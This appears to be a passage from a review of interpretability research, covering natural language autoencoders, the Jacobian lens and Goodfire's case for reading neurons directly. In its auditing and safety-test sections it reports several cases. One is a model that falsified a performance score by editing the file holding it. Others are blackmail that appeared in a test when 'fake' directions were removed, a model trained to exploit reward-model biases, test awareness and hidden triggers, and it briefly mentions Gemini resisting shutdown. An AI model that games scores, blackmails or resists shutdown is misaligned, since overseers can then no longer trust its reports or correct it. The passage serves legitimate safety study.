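The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which contributed to six of the safety findings in the previous section, consists of two language models. The first, the activation verbaliser, receives a prompt in which an activation replaces one word, and writes a short description of that activation. The second, the activation reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

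Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimise the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V(h) is the verbaliser's description and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. An SAE has almost the same objective, but its bottleneck is a list of active features instead of a few paragraphs of text. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser has to choose words, and gradients can't pass through that choice, so it learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller error.

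This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. In early experiments without this step, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Training on the summaries alone brings the explained variance to 30–40%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 60–80%.

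The researchers also looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

Invented details remain the main problem. The descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model was reading, and their rate hardly changed during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations, as were claims that recurred at several tokens compared with those that appeared once. Readers can check these claims against the passage, but safety teams want to use NLAs to learn things like whether the model suspected a test, and those claims are much harder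 to check.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether such claims at least changed in the expected direction. The descriptions mentioned tests more often when the team steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards the idea of a test, and less often when they steered it away. Mentions also tended to fall when they rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic. According to Anthropic's summary, the descriptions indicated awareness of testing on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but on less than 1% of real conversations.

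These percentages depend on an arbitrary rule. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the whole transcript as showing awareness if any one description referred to a test. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, this method detected awareness less often than the model openly wrote about being tested, apparently because the sample often missed the relevant passage. The NLA is better suited to comparing two tests than to estimating how often a model suspects it is being tested.

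### The auditing test

To test whether NLAs help with investigations, the researchers returned to the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model, used tools and wrote a report. The agent succeeded if it found the root cause of the odd behaviour, which was that the model knew about these biases.

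Agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs without access to the model's training data. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA sometimes described the model's behaviour as a known bias of reward models, usually at the token that starts the assistant's turn.

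Neither tool's own training included the fictional documents about the biases. But the NLA started as a copy of the model, which had been trained on them, so it probably already contained the knowledge it needed. An auditor at an AI company could use the same advantage, but it means the test results may reflect the NLA's prior knowledge as well as how each tool reads activations.

The researchers trained both tools on a layer where Anthropic's earlier study had already found a feature for the biases. In a real audit, nobody would know the right layer in advance, and NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the biases but not reward models. Even with this help, the agent failed in more than five runs out of six. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

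NLAs did better than SAEs here, but they were compared only with SAEs and data searches, so the result is little evidence about transcoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using NLAs to come up with hypotheses and more resource-intensive methods to test them. They don't present NLAs as a replacement for attribution graphs.

Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Ameisen and colleagues had estimated 3,844 chip-hours for a CLT on a model a third of that size. But the NLA figure leaves out the first stage of training, and one NLA reads only one layer. NLAs are also slow to run, and the researchers consider it impractical to use one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

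### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's other new tool builds on the logit lens and requires no second network. The logit lens is an older method that takes an activation from the middle of a model and multiplies it by the matrix the model uses at the end to score possible next words. This works fairly well in late layers, but in earlier layers the model may store information in a form that the final matrix can't decode.

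*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final layer would change if each number in an earlier activation changed slightly. The paper averages these tables over 1,000 prompts, and over the current and all later tokens in each:

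J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

Multiplying an activation by J estimates its effect on the final layer, and the model's output matrix converts that estimate into a score for every word.

Suppose one extra unit along a direction raises the later score for "spider" by 0.9 in a text about webs, 0.5 in a quiz about animals and 0.1 in a recipe. The average is 0.5, so if an activation contains four units of that direction, the lens adds 2 to the score for "spider", whether or not the model is about to write the word. Averaging separates what a direction generally makes the model more likely to output from its effect in one particular prompt.

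Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" partway through the model, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. This experiment is very similar to the one that replaced Texas with California, but it didn't require training a CLT.

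In another experiment, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The model must therefore also represent the language in some way that the swap doesn't affect.

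The paper measured how much of a concept the lens captures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping one word's lens direction for another's put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. The researchers then split ordinary concept vectors, which come from averaging activations, into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part typically made up only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder worked in 5%, even with both changes scaled to the same size.

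They also removed the most active lens directions at every token. The model still wrote fluently, recognised sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero, and it wrote worse summaries and rhyming poems than a much smaller model.

These results give another reason not to rely on overall reconstruction error. In the layers tested, the part of an activation that the lens can express accounted for at most 10% of the variance, but the model seems to depend on it for the kind of reasoning that safety researchers most want to follow. A transcoder or SAE could therefore have a low overall error and still reproduce this part badly. Measuring the error on this part separately would show whether that happens.

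Anthropic has also applied the lens to safety tests. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in the blackmail test, before it had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". The model normally never resorts to blackmail in this test, but it sometimes did when researchers removed those and similar directions. This agrees with the earlier experiments that suppressed SAE features and contrast vectors. In a case from the audit of Opus 4.6, the model falsified a performance score by editing the file that contained it, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the new values.

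The lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. The older logit lens finds much of the same structure, though less reliably, so the improvement may be small in later layers. Still, Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) traced some of the noise to token positions whose derivatives distort the average. Their preliminary version of the lens, in the October 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings.

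An attribution graph is meant to show how a concept arose, which neither the lens nor an NLA does. On the spider prompt, a graph is meant to show two things the lens doesn't: which words activated "spider", and whether the model could also reach the answer by a shortcut like the one from Dallas to Austin.

### Goodfire's case for neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he describes as a working hypothesis. He argues that a network's own neurons are readable, so the problem the field trained SAEs and other replacement models to solve mostly doesn't exist.

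Cammarata now rejects a view he helped create. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to be spread across several dog neurons. They took it as an example of superposition, in which the model stored "car" among unrelated neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads out that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right shape. The toy networks that stored five features in two dimensions still show that superposition can happen, so the dispute is over how much of it occurs in real models.

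He explains most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends to neighbouring concepts as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that it responded to two unrelated things.

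Neurons in models like the open model Qwen3-32B can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each direction as a "neuron pole". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and some 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. In 2023, by contrast, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron of their one-layer model an interpretability score of 0 out of 14.

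The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more systematic and uses a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model raised its loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a description, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active on a passage. After a neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations from its description undid 73% as much damage as the best possible simulation of those activations would.

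The 95% comes from a comparison with random text, which is an easy test because even a rough description of a *Titanic* neuron is enough to distinguish passages about the *Titanic* from random ones. The simulation result is more impressive because it measures the effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues also judge neurons by what they compute, not by whether the texts that activate them share a topic. This is reasonable, but it means a neuron can count as clean even if a reader would find its examples mixed. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

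In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did much better than neurons whose weak activations were set to zero. That result and Tigges and colleagues' could both be right, because they concern different levels of sparsity. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of activations, whereas Anthropic's largest CLT for its 18-layer model used about five features per layer. Neurons could be readable individually but too numerous for a person to follow in a graph. Earlier research on neurons is also mixed. Arora and colleagues' circuits favour neurons, while Shabalin and Piotrowski's test with two-word phrases favours transcoders.

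Researchers could settle much of this by building graphs from neurons and from transcoders for the same recent model, with the same number of nodes in each, and testing which graph better predicts the effects of interventions.

Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it benefits if people believe models are easy to interpret. But it had also published SAEs and traced circuits with a CLT, so it is now arguing against tools it has used itself. Regardless of these estimates, neurons have the advantage of being the same for everyone who studies a model, while two transcoders trained on that model can learn mostly different features.

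### The case for continuing with circuits

Goodfire rejects replacement models but still studies circuits. Tigges and colleagues work out what a neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons activate it and how later ones use its output. If they are right about neurons, circuit tracing would take less compute and could be used on any open model without anyone having to train transcoders for it first.

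Another argument for studying mechanisms is that a model may contain safety-relevant information that it can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which mechanistic methods might detect even if the model could not describe it. They are unsure whether an NLA would find such a trigger. An NLA also can't show which part of an activation led to its description, so an investigator who doubts the description needs another way to check it.

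*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more broadly that if researchers keep only the methods that beat simple baselines on practical tasks, they will select for performance on those tasks and not for understanding. The post argues that NLAs fail by both standards. This seems too harsh, given the auditing result and the faulty training data that an NLA helped to find. But the worry about selection is reasonable, because someone who wanted only to explain why Gemini resisted shutdown would have had no reason to invent transcoders.

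### Failure, cost or different questions

Teams moved on from transcoders partly because the method fell short of its original ambition. Both teams say that complete explanations are out of reach, and the perturbation tests showed that CLT predictions get worse over several layers. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an outsider's account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that researchers gave up hope of a single technique after feature maps turned out vaguer than they had seemed and failed to beat simpler methods. That describes the record of SAEs well, but transcoders have hardly been tested in this way, so there isn't enough evidence to say the same of them.

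The cost of training transcoders probably mattered more to outside researchers than to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which could afford to train them and did. Interpreting the graphs also takes time. In the Haiku study, a person needed an hour or two to understand a graph for a prompt of up to about a hundred tokens. A safety team may have to search thousands of transcripts, each of which can be many thousands of tokens long. NLAs are also too slow for a search of that size, but a person can read their output immediately, and the Jacobian lens needs only a matrix multiplication at each layer.

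The change in the teams' questions best explains why they changed tools. If they had moved on only because transcoders traced computation poorly, one would expect the new tools to trace it better, but Anthropic's don't trace it at all. They show what a model represents at a given moment, which an investigator needs to know when deciding whether the model realised it was breaking a rule. However, the teams changed their questions partly because the old ones were so hard to answer. If attribution graphs had worked on most prompts and on whole transcripts, Anthropic could have used them for the same investigations.
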